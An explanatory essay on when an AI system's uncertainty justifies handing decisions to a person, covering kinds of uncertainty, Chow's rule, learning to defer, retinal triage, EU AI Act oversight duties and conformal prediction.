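# Whether greater uncertainty justifies keeping humans in the loop of AI-assisted decisions

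## The argument and the kinds of uncertainty it covers

Artificial intelligence systems now advise on medical treatment, loans, hiring and criminal sentences, and sometimes make the decision themselves. A common safeguard is to keep a *human in the loop*, which means that a person must make, approve or correct a decision before it takes effect. People cannot check everything, so organisations need a way to choose which cases a person sees. An obvious way is to pick those in which the system's output is least certain. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, found that many studies keep people involved particularly where automated checks cannot provide enough confidence. Passing a case to a person instead of letting the machine decide it is called *deferral*.

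A hospital might use an AI system to estimate, from the record of a patient with chest pain, the chance of a blood clot in the lung. The treatment is a blood-thinning drug, which may save a patient who has a clot but may cause dangerous bleeding in any patient. With a doctor in the loop, the pharmacy releases the drug only after the doctor signs the order. The hospital could instead let the system's orders go out automatically while the doctor monitors them and cancels any that look wrong. The doctor is then a human *on* the loop, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes as a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

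A busy doctor's inattention delays the drug if the doctor is in the loop, but lets a wrong order through if the doctor is on the loop. Usage varies, however. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop as anyone involved in one particular algorithmic decision. This definition includes some supervisors and does not require the person to be competent.

### The steps from "uncertain" to "ask a human"

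Many people find it close to self-evident that the less certain a decision is, the stronger the case for a human taking part in it. Spelled out, the inference has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The case is uncertain.
2. The machine is therefore more likely to err on it than on other cases.
3. A person would err less on it than the machine.
4. The person can act on that advantage in time and at acceptable cost.
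5. So a person should be involved in the decision.

Uncertainty alone gives only premise 2. Suppose the system puts the probability of a clot at *p* and acts on the likelier possibility. If *p* is accurate, the system errs with a probability equal to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. That is 5% at *p* = 0.95, 40% at *p* = 0.6, and 50% at *p* = 0.5, where the hospital might as well toss a coin. So the machine's errors do concentrate in the uncertain cases. But the doctor appears nowhere in that calculation. If 0.6 is the best estimate that the patient's record allows, a doctor with the same record and nothing else will also be wrong at least 40% of the time. To do better, the doctor needs something that the machine lacks, or the machine's estimate has to be off. (The sum also treats a missed clot and a needless treatment as equally bad, which no hospital would; the rule for handing over a case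 has to weigh the two.)

An accurate *p* here means a *calibrated* one. If *p* is calibrated, about 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of a clot turn out to have one. The *Brier score*, a stricter measure, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the patient has a clot and 0.49 if not. A system that gave every patient the hospital-wide average would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it could not tell patients apart. It would have a worse Brier score than an equally well-calibrated system that could.

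Premise 3 usually goes unstated. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines a design that withholds the model's prediction from the human decision-maker when it is too uncertain. The design assumes that people judge uncertain cases better without the prediction than with it, an assumption the paper calls "frequently unwarranted". In its two examples, lending and the risk of reoffending, the outcome has not happened yet, and the loan officer or judge has no better access to the future than the model has. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes the broader complaint that promises of human oversight rest on what the scholar Ben Green calls "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

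Premise 4 can fail even where premise 3 holds. A driver may well have better judgment than a car's software about strange debris in the road. But Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen known crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, which left the driver too little time to use that judgment. They call the general mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they put a person and a machine together and expect the strengths of both without any new weaknesses.

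The best-known story in favour of a human in the loop fits the argument less well than it seems to. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces, judged a real attack unlikely, partly because five missiles were so few, and did not escalate the alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* recounts this case but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from it, since nobody hears about the occasions when such systems worked well. Also, although Petrov had doubts, the alarm itself was unequivocal, so a rule of calling a person only when the system reports uncertainty would not have called him.

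Michigan's unemployment agency is a less dramatic example of the same thing. Its MIDAS software accused benefit claimants of fraud with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. Some of that gap may be due to which cases reached a reviewer, and 44% is still a high error rate. But human review can help even when a system reports no uncertainty, so a hospital that used uncertainty as its only trigger for review would miss the errors its system made with high confidence.

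### Uncertainty about facts

The plausibility of premise 3 depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Reducible* uncertainty, which machine-learning researchers call "epistemic", is uncertainty that more data, tests or questions would remove. For example, a scan would show whether a patient has a clot. *Irreducible* or "aleatoric" uncertainty remains whatever anyone learns before the decision, because the outcome is partly chance. For example, two patients who match on everything a doctor could measure might take the same drug, and only one of them bleeds. The doctor has no advantage over the machine in predicting chance, so irreducible uncertainty cannot support premise 3, however much of it there is. If the uncertainty comes from a missing fact, a doctor may be the one to find it, though the machine may also be able to order the scan.

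The line between the two is harder to draw than these definitions suggest. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, starts from the standard way of splitting a prediction's uncertainty:

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

Here Y is the outcome, D is the data so far, and J is some unknown fact about how the world works. The left side is the total uncertainty about Y. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if J were known, and the second is what ignorance of J adds. Young proves that more data need not remove the second term, although textbooks treat it as the part that more data removes. In a hospital version of Young's construction, the system has learned only from adults, who respond to the drug at random whatever J is, while children's responses depend entirely on J. A million more adult records would leave the uncertainty about a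 child at one bit, the same as for a fair coin, but observing a single child would remove all of it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on how the data are gathered, so a hospital whose system is still unsure after years of extra training cannot conclude that the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, reach a similar view from the behaviour of chatbots and other systems built on language models. Uncertainty that is irreducible when a system must answer from the first message alone can become reducible when the system can ask a follow-up question. For example, a patient's record may not mention that the patient already takes a blood thinner, but the system can find this out by asking.

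Kirchhof and colleagues also found that the field's definitions contradict one another. For example, a system might have narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one on which the clot is certain and one on which it is impossible. One school of thought considers its epistemic uncertainty maximal because the hypotheses disagree completely, while another considers it almost nil because only two hypotheses are left. If a hospital told the system to defer to a doctor whenever epistemic uncertainty was high, it would refer this patient under the first definition but not the second.

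The third kind, *Knightian uncertainty*, is named after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unlike others to be grouped this way. Knightian uncertainty now means that the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes, are unknown. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a separate term, "radical uncertainty", for when people cannot conceive of all the relevant events.

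In the hospital, Knightian uncertainty arises when a patient has an illness no one has described before. Calibration can't be checked in this case, because there is no group of similar patients in which to compare a stated 70% with an observed frequency. That weakens premise 2 as well as premise 3, because nobody can measure the machine's error rate or the doctor's. Knight's partial solution was to group one person's past judgments, however different the cases, and look at how often they were right. The same could be done for a machine. How well a long record with familiar illnesses predicts performance on a new one depends on how closely the new situation resembles the old.

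### Uncertainty about goals

*Uncertainty about goals* is doubt about which outcome the affected people want or which moral standard applies, rather than about what is true or what will happen. Even if the hospital knew the exact odds of a clot and of a bleed, it could not tell from them how much risk of bleeding this patient would accept for a better chance of surviving the clot. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them on principle. A physician who knows this would adjust the recommendation, but the patient is the authority on whether transfusions are acceptable. Doubt about goals may therefore call for involving a different person than doubt about facts would.

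The most committed defenders of the inference tend to have this kind of uncertainty in mind. Elliott, in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, separates "technical" uncertainty, such as noisy or incomplete data, from "social" uncertainty, which covers ambiguity, competing norms and official discretion. Engineers can often manage technical uncertainty with probabilities and better data. Social uncertainty is partly deliberate, since legal systems keep some rules vague so that they can adapt as norms change, and Elliott sees it as a sign of what makes human governance irreplaceable. His evidence is preliminary. He prompted GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, with questions from real court cases and found that it tended towards surface readings of rules. His conceptual point does not depend on that model, but it does not extend to the general inference, because a judge's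 authority to settle what a vague rule means gives a doctor no advantage in reading a noisy scan.

Cox (2026) argues in the *Arizona State Law Journal* that uncertainty about which norms apply weakens the case for human judges as well as the case for machine judges. It undercuts the claim that human judges are preferable because they explain themselves, since they do not provide the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines. It also undercuts the claim that machines would decide better, since building one usually means fixing its objectives in advance, which can leave no room to consider that they might be wrong.

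### The case against the inference

Opponents can accept that a machine makes more errors when it is unsure and still deny that involving a person is the remedy. Kirchhof and colleagues want systems to retrieve missing information, ask clarifying questions and explain what remains unclear. When a question takes little effort and could change the decision, asking it may be better than handing the case to a person. People are also unsure, and often do not know it. Knight thought that the typical person's belief in their own luck was especially strong when the doubt concerned the quality of their own judgment. The preference for a human may also be a poor guide. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, found that people were less likely to use the best available algorithm in more unpredictable domains. They chose the method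 that seemed most likely to give a near-perfect answer, and so favoured riskier methods, including human judgment, that often did worse. If that is right, part of the preference for a human in uncertain cases comes from a willingness to gamble on a near-perfect answer, and the strength of that preference is not evidence for premise 3.

### Risk and uncertainty in the law

Legislators have mostly based human oversight requirements on risk rather than uncertainty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems during use. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept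 a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Uncertainty is not among the conditions. The Act defines risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A system that is 99% sure of a drug dose can therefore be high-risk if a wrong dose would kill, while a system split evenly between two wordings of an appointment reminder is not.

The strictest provision in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, regardless of the match's confidence level. There are exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats two checks as disproportionate. The rest of the article doesn't specify whether a person must approve each decision or only monitor the system and step in, and Chiodo and colleagues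 criticise the article for taking too simple a view of what a human in the loop can be.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the August 2028 date was postponed from 2 August 2027.

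Some reasons for keeping a person involved have nothing to do with error. Two of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a human in the loop are to give the law somebody to hold accountable and to respect the dignity of people who would otherwise have a machine settle something important about their lives. A patient could reasonably want both even if the system were never wrong. Because these reasons would hold without any uncertainty, they don't show whether more uncertainty strengthens the case for a human.

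## When handing a case to a person reduces expected error

If the only aim is to make fewer errors, there is a formula for when a machine should decline to decide. The classic version is Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). It covers any machine that sorts cases into classes and may abstain. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining always costs *c*. If the machine's best answer has probability *p*, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, so the machine should abstain when

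p < 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two possible answers and *c* = 0.2. In the hospital, a system following this rule would order the blood thinner if the probability of a clot was above 80%, withhold it below 20%, and abstain in between. A higher *c* narrows the middle range. At *c* = 0.5 the range disappears, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%.

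Abstaining makes a machine look better, since its error rate falls on the cases it still answers. But the patients it abstains on need a decision too, and whoever makes it will get some of them wrong. Chow's rule folds all of that into the constant *c*. If *c* stands for a doctor's mistakes, the rule assumes that the doctor is equally likely to err on every patient. Something like this may hold for a clerk who retypes smudged postcodes, but it is a poor description of a doctor, who finds some patients much harder to diagnose than others. (The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the machine's estimates are off.)

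Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proved that Chow's approach matches a more general one only if the person's loss is the same on every case. Chow's approach adds a fixed penalty to the system's total loss for each case the machine passes on. The general approach instead adds the person's loss on that case, plus a fixed penalty for asking. If the person's loss is constant, it can be included in Chow's penalty, and the two totals are identical. If it varies, the totals differ, and a machine that minimises Chow's total will pass on some of the wrong cases.

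### Comparing the machine with the person

Madras and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The system is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient would be better off with the machine's unreliable answer. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the machine to take account of the particular person who receives its difficult cases.

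Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the best policy is when all errors count equally and asking is free: hand over a case if the person is at least as likely as the machine to get it right. Their framework also allows for a cost of consulting the person. With that cost included, the machine should hand over case *x* when

e_machine(x) > e_person(x) + r

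Here e_machine(x) and e_person(x) are the probabilities that the machine and the person make an error on a case like *x*, and *r* is the burden of a review, on a scale where one error counts as 1. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) reached the same comparison by asking how to divide work between doctors and an algorithm, a task they call *triage*. They subtract the machine's expected error from the person's and give the machine the cases where the difference is largest.

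The machine's uncertainty appears only on the left side of the inequality. The right side also affects whether a person would do better (premise 3 of the argument from uncertainty) and whether the improvement is worth the resources it requires (part of premise 4).

*x* includes only the information available to the machine. A doctor who examines the patient may learn more, and e_person(x) is an average over whatever the doctor might find. The machine can therefore decide when to defer without the doctor's extra information, but it needs an estimate of how often doctors are right about patients with similar records.

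Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants to compare two systems that predicted who would reoffend on bail and passed some cases to a simulated judge. One system passed on cases according to its own uncertainty, and the other learned when to defer to this particular judge. The judge had a useful extra fact about some defendants, but the researchers reversed its prediction 30% of the time for defendants below the average age, which made it less accurate overall than the machine. When both systems passed on the same share of cases, the one that had learned to defer was always more accurate. It sent the judge more of the older defendants, and its best versions beat both the judge alone and the machine alone. Because the judge was simulated with a known flaw, the experiment confirms the logic of the rule but doesn't show how real judges err.

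### The same uncertainty with opposite results

Suppose the hospital's system assesses 1,000 patients. It is confident about 800 of them and errs on 2%, or 16. It is unsure about the other 200 and errs on 30%, or 60. A doctor would err on 5% of the 800, or 40. Handing the other 200 to the doctor would reduce expected error only if the doctor erred on fewer than 60 of them.

| Doctor's error rate on the 200 unsure cases | Errors, machine alone | Errors, doctor alone | Errors, doctor takes the unsure cases |
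|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 76 | 70 | 46 |
| 38% | 76 | 116 | 92 |

A doctor might have an error rate of 15% because an examination reveals something missing from the record. Handing over the unsure cases then removes 30 errors, and the combination performs much better than either party alone.

If the difficulty comes from chance and the machine's estimates are accurate, a doctor can at best match its 30% error rate. But suppose the doctor departs from the machine's answer for one patient in five, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. This corrects 12 of the machine's 60 errors but makes 28 of its 140 right answers wrong. The doctor then makes 76 errors on these patients, the 38% in the table, so handing them over adds 16 errors to the total.

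The machine is equally uncertain in both versions. Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2 would hand over the 200 patients each time, because the machine's 30% error rate on them is above 20%. The comparative rule would hand them over only to the first doctor. It breaks even when the doctor errs on 30% of the unsure cases if reviews carry no penalty, or 25% if each review counts as a twentieth of an error.

Handing the unsure cases to a doctor can reduce errors even if the doctor is less accurate than the machine overall. A doctor who erred on 25% of the unsure cases would make 90 errors deciding every case alone, compared with the machine's 76, but giving that doctor only the unsure cases would reduce the total to 66. Comparing only the average accuracy of doctors and a machine can't reveal this benefit.

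Uncertainty still matters because it limits how much a person can help. Even a perfect doctor could prevent only 16 errors in the 800 confident cases. If the doctor erred on 1% of them instead of 5%, handing them all over would prevent 8 errors, or one per 100 reviews. On the unsure cases, the first doctor in the table needs fewer than seven reviews per error prevented. So when reviewers' time is short, the unsure cases are a sensible place to look for improvements, as long as somebody checks that review does reduce errors there.

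### Triage of eye photographs

Raghu and colleagues tried this with real doctors' judgments. The task was to decide from photographs of the retina whether patients with diabetes needed to see a specialist about diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. They treated the grade that several doctors agreed on after discussing the image as the correct answer. They trained one neural network to predict where the diagnostic algorithm would err and another to predict where doctors would disagree, using disagreement as a stand-in for human error.

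Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%. The best division of the images between them reduced this to about 3.5%, even though individual doctors outperformed the algorithm on only about 5% of the images. Part of the gain came from reallocating the doctors' effort. Raghu and colleagues held the total number of doctors' readings fixed, so each image sent to the algorithm freed a reading for another image, and several doctors could decide a hard image by majority vote. The result therefore supports giving difficult images more human attention than a single doctor's reading.

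They also tried a simpler division that used only the algorithm's uncertainty, measured as *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is its estimated probability of disease. This measure is highest when *m* is 50%. The simpler division still beat both doctors alone and the algorithm alone, so uncertainty was a useful guide to where people could help on this task. It gained less than the division that predicted the doctors' and the algorithm's errors. Sorting the images by the actual difference in error, which no hospital could know in advance, did better still.

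### How stakes change the threshold

All of these calculations treat a missed clot and a needless treatment as equally bad. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives an example in which a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 3. With those losses, if the probability of a clot is *p*, withholding the drug has an expected loss of 3*p* and giving it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The system should treat when 3*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 25%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) uses a similar threshold for decisions such as whether to run an experiment, which should go ahead if the probability of success is at least the cost divided by the payoff.

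The hardest decision is now the patient at 25%, for whom the better choice has an expected loss of 0.75. For a patient at 50%, treating has an expected loss of 0.5, so a hospital that sent its doctors the patients closest to 50% would be sending the wrong ones. If handing over a case added a fixed total loss of 0.3, it would be worth handing over patients between 10% and 70%, compared with 30% to 70% when the two errors are equally bad. The extra patients have a fairly low chance of a clot, and a system that counted the errors equally would have sent them home without a doctor's review.

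The doctor's errors need the same weighting. Suppose a cautious doctor catches 10 clots that the machine would have missed but also treats 25 more patients who don't have one. The number of errors rises by 15, but their weighted total falls by 5. The hospital therefore needs to know how many errors of each kind the doctor makes to apply the comparative rule.

Higher stakes strengthen the case for human review only when the reviewer errs less often than the machine. In the example of 1,000 patients, the doctor who errs on 15% of the unsure cases prevents 0.15 errors per review. If a review costs $30 and an error costs $100, that review saves $15 and isn't worth doing. If an error costs $10,000, it saves $1,500. The doctor who errs on 38% adds 0.08 errors per review, which costs $8 at the lower stakes and $800 at the higher ones, on top of the $30. Tying oversight to risk, as the EU AI Act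 does, therefore directs it to the decisions where a good review would help most and a bad one would do the most damage. A reviewer who never changes the machine's decision can't reduce errors at any stakes.

Some people regard a machine's error as worse than the same error by a person, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the machine's errors by a weight. In the example, a weight above about 1.27 would justify giving the unsure cases even to the doctor who errs on 38% of them, and a weight above 2.5 would justify giving a doctor the confident cases too. On the eye photographs, however, Raghu and colleagues could pick out a group of images, 44% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors, or 35% using its uncertainty alone. No weight would justify giving those images to a doctor, although an algorithm with no errors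 on a test set may still make some later.

A lower total can also hide who bears the errors. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system for detecting offensive tweets wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the machine alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. When the tweets were divided between them by comparing their confidence, the gap was 0.449, about twice that of the machine alone.

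### Learning the person's error rate

The comparative rule needs an estimate of how often the person errs on each kind of case, and researchers have studied this much less than the machine's error rate. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on the subject and found that only 10 modelled uncertainty on the human side.

A system can learn which cases to hand over by training on past cases that record what the machine could see, what the person decided and what the right answer was. Raghu and colleagues train separate models to predict the machine's errors and the person's, then compare the predictions. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a single model that has "defer" as an extra output beside its possible answers. On each past case, training raises the score of the right answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the person got that case right.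 With enough data, each answer's score becomes proportional to the probability that the answer is right, and the score of "defer" becomes proportional to the probability that the person is right.

In the example, when the machine is unsure about a patient, its two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the doctor is right 85% of the time, the three outputs settle at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.85, each divided by their sum, or about 38%, 16% and 46%. The third output, "defer", has the highest score, so the doctor gets the case. If the doctor is right 62% of the time, the scores are about 43%, 19% and 38%, and the machine decides.

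Training the parts together also lets a limited machine concentrate on the cases the person gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated person who recognised five categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. With only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for separate models.

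Better training can't make up for missing records, though. Suppose a doctor has seen 20 of the unsure cases and erred on 4. The observed error rate is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, which is too wide to tell whether the doctor should get these cases. Since only a fifth of patients fall into the unsure group, collecting 20 records takes about 100 patients. The hospital also has to find out what the right answers were, which may take months or a panel of other doctors.

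A new reviewer has no records. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, note that systems trained on a fixed group of people do poorly with anyone outside it. Their method summarises each person's behaviour from a few past decisions and fills in the rest using patterns from other people. With about 50 labelled decisions per person, it closed most of the gap to a system with complete records, including for people who were not in its training data. The method requires each person to be consistently right or consistently wrong on any given type of image. The tests used simulated people designed to behave this way, and real doctors may not.

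In the same experiments, deferring to the wrong person lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the machine alone was right 76.3% of the time. With simulated people who knew eight of the ten categories, the two versions of the method that adapted most fully to each person gained about 13 percentage points. With people who knew only two categories, those versions fell 0.9 and 3.6 points below the machine alone, and a system that treated everyone as the same fell 11.8 points below. A system that knew the true error rates could never do worse than the machine alone, because it could decide every case itself. The shortfall therefore comes from mistakes in learning when to defer and to whom.

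Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid training a deferral system, partly because conventional ones need retraining whenever the group of experts changes. Their method takes the machine's set of plausible answers and picks the expert who is best at telling them apart. This approach cut the number of labels needed per expert by up to 91.3% while maintaining accuracy when data were scarce.

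Even a well-measured error rate can go out of date within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. The same rise in error would take the first doctor in the example from 15% to 26%, most of the way to the break-even point of 30%. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks such changes and gives the machine more cases as the person tires. On CIFAR-10, using the recorded answers of three real people, it improved accuracy by 0.8 to 3.8 points over a system that assumed a constant error rate, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Their chest X-ray test also showed a gain, but they simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

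Mou and colleagues' system gets data on a person's accuracy only from the cases it hands over. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it cannot detect that the doctor has recovered. The researchers suggest handing over an occasional case to update the estimate of the doctor's accuracy, even though this sometimes leads to a worse decision.

### Asking a person about part of a case

A hospital or court can hand a person only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask which parts of a decision to hand over. In their study of scientific peer review, an AI model scores each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a human reviewer judges only a few of them. A statistical model then combines both sets of judgments to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

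In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

b² × v

where *v* is the variation in human judgments of that aspect that the AI's scores can't predict, and *b* measures how strongly this unpredicted part bears on the final score. If either is zero, there is no point in asking. For example, if the AI rates every paper's clarity exactly one point too high, the statistical model can subtract the point, and a reviewer's opinion on clarity would add nothing. A large disagreement between AI and human is therefore a poor reason to consult the human if the disagreement is predictable.

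Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They deliberately used cheap AI models, all well behind today's best. One of them, GPT-5-mini, was off by 1.87 points on average when asked directly for a score out of ten, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. A statistical model trained on GPT-5-mini's scores for ten aspects of each paper was off by about 0.70. Human judgments on all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.481, and combining the AI's scores with human judgments on three aspects did about as well, at 0.475. With the other two AI models, using human judgments on three aspects brought the error within 0.013 points of that of the full human review.

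Plausible alternatives did worse than the rule. Picking two or three aspects at random increased the error by 0.08 to 0.17 points, and picking the two on which the AI and the human seemed most likely to disagree increased it by 0.08 to 0.14 points. Ranking aspects by *b* alone, ignoring what the AI could already predict, often did worse than picking at random.

The rule's success supports case-by-case deferral less than it might seem to. When allowed three questions, it asked about the same three aspects of every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A fixed checklist of those three would have done equally well, and a version that adapted its questions to each paper's AI scores did slightly worse. An AI model extracted the human judgments from published reviews, and the target was the average score from those same reviews. Tan and colleagues reduced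 this overlap by using one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' scores, and three aspects still recovered 88.7% to 94.5% of the improvement available from all ten. But the experiment treats the reviewers' average as the truth throughout, so it measures how well a system can reproduce human judgment from a few answers and assumes that reproducing it is the right goal.

The rule also never selected ethics as a topic to ask about. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human judgments barely varied, and a formula based on variation gave the topic almost no value. Tan and colleagues recommend that a conference decide in advance which topics a person must always judge. Requiring a person to judge ethics added one question per paper and changed the average error by at most 0.0071 points.

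## Whether a machine can tell when it is likely to be wrong

The comparative rule depends on the machine's chance of error in each case, which nobody can observe directly. The hospital sees only the confidence figure the system gives with each answer. In the example of 1,000 patients, this figure was very useful because 60 of the machine's 76 errors fell among the 200 patients with low confidence figures. If confidence were unrelated to error, those 200 patients would include only about 15 of the errors, and the doctor would work the same hours to review a quarter as many mistakes.

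### Ways of measuring confidence

The measure of confidence that takes the least extra computation is the probability a model already computes when it answers. A classifier divides 100% among the possible answers, and the top answer's share serves as its confidence. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. These probabilities work for one-word answers but poorly for sentences, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often keep these probabilities from their customers.

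Another approach is to put the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, so comparing them would have revealed that it was guessing. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. Repetition is much better at exposing guesses than at exposing mistakes that the model makes every time.

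Models give unstable answers even to some easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%.

The third measure is to ask the model how confident it is. *Blind Spots* (2026) does this with AI agents before they start a computing task. Each model estimates its chance of success five times from the instructions alone. The researchers then compare the average estimate with how often the model succeeds over repeated attempts. Such a forecast could let a person take over before the agent has changed anything.

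*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right. The paper's results on abstention are more encouraging, because in all 16 pairings of four reasoning models with four sets of questions, the models abstained more often when their first answer was wrong than when it was right.

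### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any of these confidence figures into a set of answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses. Suppose the hospital's system now picks between four causes of chest pain, and the hospital wants the true cause to be in the set for at least 80% of patients. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take some past patients who were not in the training data and whose diagnosis the hospital now knows. Nine will do for an example.
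2. Look up the probability that the system gave to each patient's true diagnosis. Say these were 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.
3. Add one to the number of patients and multiply by the chosen rate: 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-highest probability, 30%, becomes the cut-off.
4. For each new patient, put every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30% into the set.

| New patient | Clot | Pneumonia | Heart attack | Muscle strain | Set |
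|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 6% | 4% | Clot |
| B | 45% | 35% | 15% | 5% | Clot, pneumonia |

The system can act on patient A, but patient B needs a doctor or another test.

To prove this, we can rank the probability the system gave the new patient's true diagnosis among the nine it gave the old patients' true diagnoses. If the new patient comes from the same population, all ten positions are equally likely, and in eight of them the probability is at or above the cut-off. The proof doesn't require the system to be accurate or calibrated. A worse system would have given lower probabilities to the true diagnoses, so its cut-off would be lower and its sets larger.

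However, the guarantee covers all patients, not specifically the ones the system decides alone. For 100 patients, the guarantee allows 20 sets to miss the true diagnosis. If 40 of the sets hold a single diagnosis and all 20 misses are among them, half of the automatic decisions are wrong even though the guarantee holds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws this distinction for systems that use conformal methods to decide when to withhold an answer. The methods limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers given.

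### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes up to four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option has a letter, and the model assigns probabilities to the letters rather than the full sentences, so sentence length doesn't skew the results. If only one option clears the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the person the options that cleared it and asks which one they meant. The researchers calibrated the cut-off on 400 example situations, which took them about an hour and a half to label for one-step tasks.

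In an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%, the robot settled on an acceptable plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it succeeded in 62%. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, needed help in 81% of trials to achieve the same success rate. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, an older model biased towards the last two lettered options, plans still succeeded 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help in 86% of trials. In practice, the guarantee holds with a poor model because the person answers more questions.

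Ren and colleagues also tried measuring confidence by how often the model picked the same option across 20 differently worded prompts. This did well at some settings, but it took 20 times the computation, and in some situations the model never picked the right option. The right option then had an estimated probability of zero, so any cut-off low enough to include it in the set would include every other option too.

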